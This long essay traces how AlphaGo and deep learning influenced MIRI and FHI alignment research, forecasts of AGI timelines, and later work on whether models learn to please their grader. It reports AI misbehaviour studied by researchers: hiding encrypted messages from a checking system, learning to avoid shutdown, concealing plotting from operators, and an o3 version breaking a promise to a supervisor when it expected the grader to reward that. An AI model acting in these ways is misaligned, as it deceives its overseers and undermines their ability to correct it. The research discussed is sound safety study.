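$$p_{n+1} \approx \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(p_n)\big)$$

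Amplification combines many uses of an AI into a slower but more capable system, and distillation trains a fast network to imitate that system.

In AlphaGo Zero, tree search amplifies the network. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B 60%. The search runs the network on many later positions and visits A 1,200 times and B 400 times. Training then shifts the network towards 75% for A and 25% for B. The next search uses this better network and can find still better moves.

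In Christiano's plan, a person takes the place of the search. The person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current AI and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the person uses copies of the new AI for harder questions. Christiano hoped the AI would become more capable in each round while still trying to do what the person wanted. The plan would be useful for tasks that have no score, such as giving good advice.

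Yudkowsky also noticed the resemblance, and in the post that MIRI published that week, he described AlphaGo Zero's network as trained by Christiano-style capability amplification. The comparison fits because the program had only its own searches to imitate.

But Yudkowsky was comparing how the systems become more capable, and did not mean that Christiano's plan would keep an AI aligned. In 2018 he explained why he doubted that it would. Researchers understand tree search, and the rules of Go determine who has won, so the results of games keep correcting the network. No comparable rules determine whether advice is good. He also imagined a large group of people who each carry out one small step of an optimisation algorithm that none of them understands. Even if they all meant well, they could not tell whether the algorithm was serving a good or bad purpose, so a system made of aligned parts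 is not necessarily aligned.

A commenter on Christiano's post worried more about distillation. Ordinary training may produce a network that imitates the group well on the examples it has seen but behaves differently on new ones, and the commenter thought preventing this might be the hardest part of the plan.

Christiano found the comparison practical because researchers could build a possible solution directly into a system like AlphaGo Zero and see whether it worked. If powerful AI looked like AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, this might get them much of the way to an aligned AI. The leading language models in 2026 use neural networks and reinforcement learning, but they first learn to imitate enormous amounts of human writing. In that respect they are closer to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which started by learning from human games.

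## What did MIRI and FHI change in their work?

In March 2016, while AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol, members of LessWrong asked whether MIRI should change course because of neural networks. Seven weeks after the match, MIRI announced that half its team would spend at least a year on AI that resembled the machine learning of the day. MIRI gave reasons other than AlphaGo for the change, and many of the new programme's ideas are older than DeepMind's announcement.

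### The agenda of 2014

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the research that MIRI was already doing. They chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". They also wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and whose solutions would help make AI safe, not just more capable. They also looked for work that nobody could safely leave to an AI. For example, people might let a very capable AI improve computer vision, but they could not trust it to design safeguards against its own deception.

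Most of these problems were about idealised reasoning. One was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so anyone with the full plans of a complicated machine should know where a ball dropped into it will come out. A real reasoner can have the plans and still be unsure, because the calculation is too long. Another problem came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy will make the same choice. A program that uses standard causal reasoning doesn't take this into account, so both copies betray each other and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

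Soares and Fallenstein explained the value of such theory with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal program that would search the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but it defines what practical chess programs approximate. MIRI wanted a theory that would do the same for general intelligence.

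MIRI's researchers accepted that somebody might build superintelligence using methods that nobody understood well, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it, so they wanted the theory to come first. The success of neural networks was therefore no reason to abandon the agenda, though it might be a reason to hurry. They granted that the work might seem premature while superintelligent systems were "still firmly in the domain of futurism", and that such early research might turn out to be irrelevant. But they thought it much riskier to make no preparations, so they called for a significant effort on alignment as soon as possible.

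### The agenda of 2016

On 4 May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda. Jessica Taylor would lead it, working with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, while the rest of the team continued with the first. Taylor wrote that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be "very powerful and general". Taylor's group would therefore study what would follow if techniques like these succeeded in creating AGI, though MIRI did not predict that they would. In a talk that summer, which MIRI (2017) later put online, Taylor called it "plausible" that AGI would have much in common with the machine learning of the time.

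The May announcement did not mention AlphaGo or DQN, but the full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), listed both among four recent advances. The other two were a system that captioned images and one that learned visual concepts from a single example. The paper credited AlphaGo with beating the world champion, although the article it cited reports the win over Fan Hui.

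They also used Atari games to illustrate a risk. If a program is rewarded for its score and finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch instead of playing the game as its programmers intended. A more capable learner is more likely to find the glitch, so better learning can produce a worse result.

The agenda had eight problems:

| Problem | What the researchers wanted |
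|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | A system that notices when its training examples do not settle a case, and asks a person |
| Human imitation | A system that reliably does what a trusted person would do on a difficult task |
| Informed oversight | A learner that helps a person to judge its work |
| Environmental goals | A system that puts a sandwich in the room instead of fooling the camera that checks for one |
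| Conservative concepts | A system that makes ordinary screwdrivers, not tiny ones that happen to fit its definition |
| Impact measures | A system that builds a house without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials |
| Mild optimisation | A system that does a job well enough without trying as hard as it can |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no incentive to deceive its operators, collect resources or resist shutdown |

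The first problem is Yudkowsky's 2006 tank story restated as a research question. The other problems also predated that spring. The 2014 agenda already had short passages on ambiguous training data, systems that resist shutdown and limiting a system's impact. Taylor and colleagues gave these subjects far more attention and connected them to existing work in machine learning.

### Informed oversight

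This problem came largely from Christiano. Suppose a system writes stories and a person rewards the good ones. The system could reword a published story. The person might not notice, even if they were much more intelligent than the system, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

Taylor and colleagues gave a purer example, in which one system draws pictures of cats and another must check that the first is not hiding messages in them. Computers store the colour of each point in a picture as a number, and in a picture with no hidden message the last binary digits of these numbers are random. The first system could replace those digits with an encrypted message, which also looks random to anyone without the key. Greater intelligence therefore does not help the second system tell which pictures contain messages.

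Christiano suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. The storyteller, for example, would list the works it had drawn on. Its reward would depend on both the quality of the story and how informative the report was, giving it a reason to disclose the copying even if the story then got a low mark. But nobody knew what a report should contain in general, because a list of works exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message, and people cannot ask about kinds of misconduct they have not thought of.

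### Mild optimisation

Bostrom had suggested building systems that accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues pointed out, as Bostrom had acknowledged, that such a system might still accept an extreme plan. If it is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily meets the requirement.

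In 2015 Taylor had proposed an alternative called quantilisation. It starts from some ordinary way of choosing plans, such as picking the kinds of plan that people usually make. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of picking plan $a$ in this way. The system ranks the plans by their chance of success, keeps the best fraction $q$, and chooses among those at random, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. It never picks any plan with a probability above $p(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that plan $a$ would do, which may be unknown but is never negative, then

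$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c(a)]$$

With $q$ at 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary plan. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the system will choose a catastrophic plan at most once in 10,000 choices. A system that always chooses the plan most likely to succeed has no such limit, because that plan may be catastrophic.

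The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound on harm becomes useless. Taylor and colleagues saw the main difficulty as finding a set of ordinary plans that are safe to choose from at random but good enough that the top 1% will probably accomplish the task.

They also suggested a test based on Atari games. Researchers could build games with deliberate glitches that only a clever sequence of moves could exploit, then look for learning methods that score well without using the glitches.

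### Why MIRI took up machine learning

The preparations began before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, though AlphaGo may have encouraged MIRI. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch had all joined MIRI in 2015, and Christiano had published some of the ideas behind the agenda as essays that autumn.

Soares did not think MIRI had changed direction. In October 2016, during the public question session *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, someone said that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically. He answered that the second agenda was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views of the problem. Taylor, like Christiano, gave extra weight to the case in which AGI came soon, and found real learning systems easier to think about because they were concrete.

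In a strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) said that one of several reasons for the agenda was that it could draw machine-learning researchers into alignment. Soares also reported that a $300,000 gift from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson helped MIRI grow faster, though the gift arrived too late to explain the choice of subject.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and Chris Olah of Google, Christiano and others, came out in June 2016. MIRI had announced Taylor's agenda a month earlier, so the paper cannot have prompted it, although Taylor had already thanked Amodei and Olah for discussions. In July, MIRI compared the approaches in *New paper* (2016). "Concrete Problems" started with the long-term problems closest to existing systems, while agent foundations started with the ones that people understood least. Taylor's agenda fell between them. MIRI expected it to help most if advanced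 AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from current techniques.

Splitting the work in half was therefore a hedge. If the team had concluded that AGI would be a neural network, it would have had less reason to leave half its effort on an agenda that assumed no particular design.

### The strategy post of April 2017

A year later, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* gave the clearest sign that its staff had changed their minds about how far off AGI was. Senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. On average, the research staff gave a "moderately higher probability" to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. But they disagreed with each other, and together they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by then.

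These words fit many different numbers. A rise from 15% to 25% would be consistent with them, as would a rise from 30% to 45%. For comparison, the median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives, for 2035,

$$10\% + \frac{2035-2022}{2040-2022} \times 40\% \approx 39\%$$

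which leaves a 61% chance that it would not arrive by 2035. That also fits "medium-to-high". MIRI's staff had moved towards shorter timelines, but they may only have reached the view that a typical respondent held before DQN. The phrase "a year or two" is also too loose to show whether they moved before or after AlphaGo.

MIRI gave four reasons and said there were others. AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, so more talented people would probably enter it. More researchers were willing to think about AGI, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had stated that AGI was their goal. These groups were also showing clearer signs of profitability. The fourth reason was AlphaGo, the only one of the four about what a program could do.

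AlphaGo led MIRI to lower its estimate of how many major new ideas AI would need to match humans at other tasks. MIRI explained in a footnote that "contemporary techniques run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled" to a task as hard for people, and as dependent on recognising patterns, as professional Go. It did not consider the program itself a large conceptual advance.

Brundage had started from much the same facts in February 2016. He thought AlphaGo was less of a leap because DeepMind had relied on hardware, data and effort. MIRI found it more worrying for the same reason, because if DeepMind had needed no great new idea for Go, perhaps nobody would need many for other tasks. This argument is better than the one in Yudkowsky's first post because it does not depend on AlphaGo working like the human cortex. But it still depends on how many other tasks resemble Go, which was the main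 disagreement on LessWrong.

MIRI reasoned that if AGI was closer, fewer important new organisations would appear before it arrived, and the existing ones would have more influence over it. Good relations with the leading groups therefore mattered more. MIRI was already working on a research project with DeepMind, and it now aimed most of its outreach at DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy. The paper "Concrete Problems" had earlier led MIRI to spend less time on the AI community at large and more on researchers it already knew at the big laboratories.

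The possibility of early AGI also affected MIRI's choice of research, because some lines of work would in that case take too long to produce results, and an early AGI was more likely to resemble current machine learning. MIRI said it had already been moving toward work that would produce results sooner and work that applied to systems like current ones, but was now doing so faster and with more confidence.

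MIRI also planned to do more of its work in private. Some of its new research might help people build AGI as well as align it, so MIRI decided not to publish that research until at least late 2017. It did not want to shorten the time left for alignment or make its researchers weigh the danger of every new result. The arrangement lasted longer than planned. MIRI published less from 2017 onwards, so its papers are a poorer guide to what its staff believed.

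### What became of the 2016 agenda

MIRI cut back on Taylor's new agenda that same year, although one might have expected the shorter timelines to help it. The agenda was mostly about error tolerance (keeping an AI safe despite its designers' mistakes) and value specification (giving it the right goals). Progress had been disappointing from the start. Soares predicted each year's progress and then graded it on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

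| Research area | 2015 | 2016, predicted | 2016, achieved | 2017, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI graded both main areas of its new agenda below forecast for 2016, and its older work at or above forecast. Each grade depends on the largest single result in that area, which may be unfair to a programme in its first year. The grades still show that MIRI had reason to be disappointed before it cut back.

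In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) reported that it had reduced its focus on the agenda. It still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers working on the agenda had left on good terms for other projects, which was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had budgeted. MIRI did not explain whether they left because the work had stalled or whether their departure caused the cutback.

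In 2017 MIRI started new lines of research that relied much more on programming and experiments than its theoretical work did, and it began to hire engineers. It kept most of this work private, and its leaders concluded in 2020 that the effort had largely failed.

MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, which helped it expand. About 42% of the money came from people who gave cryptocurrency during that year's boom. MIRI had already announced its new plans in April, and it said the unexpected income let it carry them out more confidently. Some of its growth was therefore due to rising cryptocurrency prices, which were unrelated to AlphaGo.

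### A button that a robot does not learn to avoid

FHI's best-known technical work of 2016 was *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong of FHI wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. They asked how an operator could repeatedly interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid the interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than an indoor one. As a result, the interruptions may teach the robot to stay inside, even though its owners want it to fetch boxes.

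Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a change in the robot's own behaviour. Pressing the button forces the robot to take a different action, as if it had chosen that action itself. Whether this affects what the robot learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, the basis of DQN, values an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A similar algorithm called Sarsa moves its estimate towards

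$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

where $r$, $\gamma$ and $s'$ are the reward, the discount factor and the next situation, as in DQN, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the robot actually takes next, whether or not it is the best one.

Suppose that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that each round ends after one box. Stepping outside earns nothing, but the robot can then earn 1. Q-learning values stepping outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often people press the button. Sarsa takes the forced shutdowns into account, so if people interrupt the robot half the time, it values stepping outside at 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

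The result has a price. If people interrupted the robot every time it went outside, it would never discover what carrying a box earns. The button must therefore sometimes fail during learning. In one version of the proof, the button works with a probability of

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times that the robot has been in that situation and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c$ at 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller $c$ makes it more reliable from the beginning but leaves the robot fewer chances to learn.

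The proof for Q-learning also requires a finite number of situations and a separate value for every action in each one. DQN estimates its values with a neural network, so the proof does not cover it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, like the self-play training of AlphaGo's policy network, could be made safe in the same way. They also assumed that the designers had given the robot the right reward. That summer, Taylor and colleagues wrote that the available methods for handling shutdown still had major shortcomings.

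Armstrong had already written a report for FHI in 2010 on making an AI indifferent to changes in its goals, so AlphaGo had little to do with the choice of subject. This time a DeepMind researcher had joined him, and their results applied to algorithms that people actually used.

### The survey of 2016

FHI also helped to measure what machine-learning researchers expected. Three of the five people who wrote the next large survey belonged to FHI, including Grace, who had studied progress in Go for MIRI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory.

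*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Averaging the curves fitted to each person's answers gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply, and their 50% point was 122 years away. The two questions are logically almost the same, so a change of wording moved the forecast by 77 years. For the first question, the 50% point was 30 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America.

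Some of the narrower questions used DeepMind's programs as a yardstick:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge | 8.8 | 38 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | 42 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 43.4 | 31 |

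AlphaGo had already beaten Lee, so the Go question was about how efficiently a program learns. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. A program would therefore have to learn from 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo had. The median forecast for this was about 2034. Researchers evidently regarded AlphaGo's need for so much data as a serious limitation, as its critics on LessWrong did. Their forecast for mathematics, about 2059, was far too late, since by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

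The 2061 date is two decades later than the 2040 median in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey from before DQN, but the two surveys differ too much to show that AlphaGo made researchers expect AGI later. Müller and Bostrom set an easier standard, asking only about matching a typical worker in most professions. They also questioned different people and reported the median answer, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged. Averaging matters because respondents could name years as late as 5000. Among the most-cited authors in the earlier survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2072.

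The 2016 survey cannot measure AlphaGo's effect because nobody had asked the same researchers the same question before AlphaGo. The best evidence of a change is that 67% thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, while 10% thought it had progressed faster in the first. The median career was six years, so many were comparing the period of DQN and AlphaGo with the few years before it.

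The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a similar question in 2017. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that he also asked people who had been reading online about Libratus, a program that had beaten professionals at poker, and they gave 2039. Their earlier date may reflect the news about Libratus or their lack of expertise, and the survey cannot separate the two.

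Researchers' forecasts barely changed for several years after AlphaGo. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which they estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, got about the same date in 2022. When it asked again in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the date had moved to 2047.

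## Which changes of view came late, and how have the early ones held up?

MIRI's leaders made their plainest admissions about deep learning between December 2020 and January 2024, about five to eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. By then they had tried to find a replacement for deep learning and given up.

### MIRI's attempt to replace deep learning

In 2017 MIRI's staff shortened their timelines, partly because of AlphaGo, but MIRI also cut back its machine-learning agenda. Its leaders put most of their hope in a different technology. In November 2018 they said that one aim of their new, mostly private research was to find entirely new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as "an alternative to gradient-descent-style machine learning foundations". Gradient descent is the method DeepMind's programs used to adjust their weights.

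This research supported a plan that MIRI had published in November 2017. MIRI wanted a responsible project to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to develop technology that would stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AGI. The builders would need to understand how their system worked internally, which nobody could do with a large neural network. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about neural networks in 2006, and it still applied after AlphaGo.

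On 20 December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. He was disappointed by progress in the part that had excited him most, the search for practical new foundations.

Soares was judging an attempt to build something other than a neural network, not admitting a mistake about what neural networks could do. His statement is more relevant to the bet Wei Dai had described in March 2016, that MIRI's contrarian approach would prove much easier or better than the mainstream one. MIRI had now stopped backing the latest version of that approach. Outsiders can't tell whether its ideas were wrong or just too slow, because MIRI kept most of the work private.

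### Yudkowsky's concession of 2021

Yudkowsky made his broadest concession about deep learning in a margin comment on a shared document. In September 2021 he had been debating AI risk with the researcher Richard Ngo, and Jaan Tallinn wrote notes on the debate. Tallinn understood Yudkowsky to believe in a "pit of generality". An AI that came close enough to its edge would fall in, meaning it would improve itself catastrophically fast.

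On 18 September Yudkowsky replied that he was confident of this for an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but less sure how far below that level it might still happen. He added that deep learning in the 2010s had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson".

In the 2008 debate on takeoff, Yudkowsky had expected the enormous gains to come mainly from an AI that improved its own design. In 2021 he allowed for an earlier stage, which he and Tallinn called the slide, in which people make a system far more capable just by training it for longer or on more chips. The edge is the point where the AI becomes able to reach superintelligence by itself, and the fall comes after that. Yudkowsky said that he could not predict how fast a slide would go, but that an AI that slid far enough would reach the edge.

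He took his error as a warning that reality may be more extreme than the part of his view he is sure of, so the threshold might be lower than he could prove. He didn't conclude that he had worried too much. He had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo Zero in 2017. But the same error could also make a reader trust his other predictions less, including the sudden change he expected past that threshold. A long, gradual change that depends on ever more chips is close to what Christiano expected, because companies have to pay for it and everyone can watch it happen.

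The record of the 2008 debate survives, so anyone can check that Yudkowsky relied on self-improvement then. But he had published no rate at which he expected neural networks to improve, so his later recollection is the only evidence of what he expected. His recollection is also the only evidence for the expectation he described in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in March 2023, when he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would get.

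### GPT-4 and the turn to policy

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". He said the staff already had short timelines, but these models made some of them more inclined to think that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In 2017 AlphaGo had already led MIRI to lower its estimate of how many big ideas were missing.

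Bourgon also published numbers, which the 2017 strategy post lacked. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. In 2017, the research staff had given a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. The shift is large, but some of it may be because MIRI hired and lost people in between.

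In its strategy for 2013, MIRI had decided to put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. A decade later it put policy first, and wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had proved more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* in March 2023, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

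Not everyone at MIRI agreed. A dissenting note in the announcement argued that MIRI was still best at research and should work on safety standards and on evidence that could persuade government scientists and AI companies. One reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

Another change in MIRI's plans is much harder to date. In 2013 its leaders still thought that MIRI, or a similar group, might have to build a friendly AI that would secure humanity's whole future. By November 2017 they wanted only a minimal AGI that would carry out one limited task and leave the larger decisions to people. In a later LessWrong discussion, one person recalled an intentional switch around 2016 but was not confident of the date. Another used an AI tool to search for evidence and arrived at 2014 or 2015. AlphaGo could have contributed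 to a change in 2016 but not to one in 2014, and the first official statement of the new plan came too late to settle the question.

### Were short timelines a scam?

While some writers were slow to shorten their timelines, Jessica Taylor thought that others had shortened theirs for bad reasons. In a 2019 essay, Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda in 2016, called short timelines a scam. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret because they might help somebody build AGI sooner. Her colleague had called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

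Part of her argument was that people who promise results soon tend to raise more money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project 1.3 billion euros, and by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

Fear of rivals can have the same effect. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent machines, and American companies and the Defense Department started large projects in response. The Japanese programme achieved little of what it had promised. Some American computer scientists later admitted in private that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get government money.

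Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished their critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, his colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that deep learning could not reason, prominent researchers replied that they had long known this and that he should offer a solution. If critics of one route to AGI must propose another, the public will hear mostly about routes to AGI.

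She thought most of these people were deceiving themselves, and did not accuse them of conscious lying. She also said she was not certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

Readers disputed nearly every step of Taylor's argument. One of them, evidently Scott Alexander, objected to using "scam" for honest reasoning with an unconscious bias. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay to prove a bias towards long timelines. Taylor answered that she couldn't have. Another commenter argued that AI researchers were under pressure to favour long timelines, because that was the respectable view, especially for people who remembered the "AI winters", when disappointment with the field had dried up its funding. Zachary Lipton, a professor whom Taylor had quoted against Marcus, wrote that she had left out some context and that he was more sceptical than Marcus about AGI coming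 soon. She added a note to the essay.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy by analogy with nuclear weapons, arguing that physicists who openly discussed whether a bomb was possible would have helped others build one. The same person pointed out that people may sensibly plan for early AGI without thinking it likely, so others can mistake their priorities for a distorted forecast. Taylor had planned this way herself in 2016. As a compromise, somebody then suggested that a person with private reasons could publish a full probability distribution, explain the reasons that are safe to share, and state roughly how much of the argument they were keeping back, so that readers could discount the forecast as they saw fit. MIRI had done nothing like this in 2017.

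People can have incentives to claim a short timeline whether or not it is right, so those incentives don't show that it is wrong. They would also lead us to expect MIRI and FHI to announce shorter timelines after the Atari results, but neither seems to have done so. Taylor's argument about secrecy was stronger. From 2017 MIRI asked donors and readers to trust research they could not see, and three years later its leaders judged that this research had largely failed.

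Taylor's side of the argument about AI itself has held up badly. She wrote that she had little to add to Marcus on the technical questions, and Marcus had said in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inference. Neural networks now prove difficult theorems. In 2019, a commenter who worked on practical uses of deep learning warned of an inevitable crash when public opinion turned against it. Six years later, apparently the same person wrote, "I was way too bearish", and said that the boosters had been right to think AI underrated. This is better evidence of a changed mind than most, because both comments are in the same thread. Taylor's doubt that AGI would arrive within 20 years is still unresolved, since that period ends in 2039.

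### Text came first

The first neural networks with a very wide range of abilities were language models, which learned by predicting the next word of texts that people had written and had no score to maximise beyond the accuracy of their predictions. A reader of the DQN and AlphaGo papers could easily have expected AGI to be a larger program of the kind they described, an agent that starts with almost nothing and learns by maximising a reward. In November 2016 Christiano thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train an AGI without new ideas. Brundage had come closer than most to what happened in February 2016, when he asked his question about a Google assistant.

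Reinforcement learning later came back. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that the technique behind the Go and chess programs had "finally worked" for general-purpose systems. OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-4o into o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

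Critics on LessWrong said in 2016 that Go was unusually suited to machines because its rules settle who has won. They were right about why the method worked so well there, but they underestimated how many useful tasks could be given similar rules for judging success once a network had already learned a great deal from text.

The order of events also affects which dangers to expect. During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo probably had no model of people. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, he argued that a system that predicts human writing will learn early how people model each other, because much of what people write is about what other people think. Learning to win at Go through self-play does not teach this. He therefore expected a system trained on text to learn sooner that it should hide its intentions. It might plot openly at first, but then its operators would train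 the plotting away, or it would realise that they were watching, and the operators would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

He also thought that reading an AI's thoughts was far beyond anyone's ability in the days of GPT-3. Reasoning models have partly changed this, because they write out their working in words before they act. This text doesn't fully show what drives a model's behaviour, but researchers can search it for signs that the model is thinking about how to get a high score from whatever grades it.

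### Do models learn to please the grader?

Yudkowsky's story of the tank detector may have been apocryphal, but similar cases were well documented by 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a network that was supposed to find pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Another program, rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, learned to run to the right instead.

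Højmark and his co-authors work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They were interested in how a model may learn the wrong lesson from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Instead of learning to do what its developers want, the model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which they call reward-seeking. DQN predicted its future score but had no representation of anyone having set up the scoring, so it could not be a reward-seeker in this sense. A language model could be, because its training data includes text about graders.

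Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and the developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks.

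Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a model shows a feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the developers $D$ want the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Telling the model about the grader alone would not have worked. In an early trial, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders. It read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style for their sake. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt has a different problem, since a capable model may recognise the test. When the researchers tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

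The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. In conflicts between users, leaders and European law, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little.

The most worrying result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

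| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early gap is 16 percentage points and the late one is 78. In terms of odds, the belief about the grader multiplied the early version's odds of breaking the promise by about 2, and the late version's by

$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$$

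Before it read any of the documents, the late version of the model already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behavior changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, which means it was honest mainly when it thought honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

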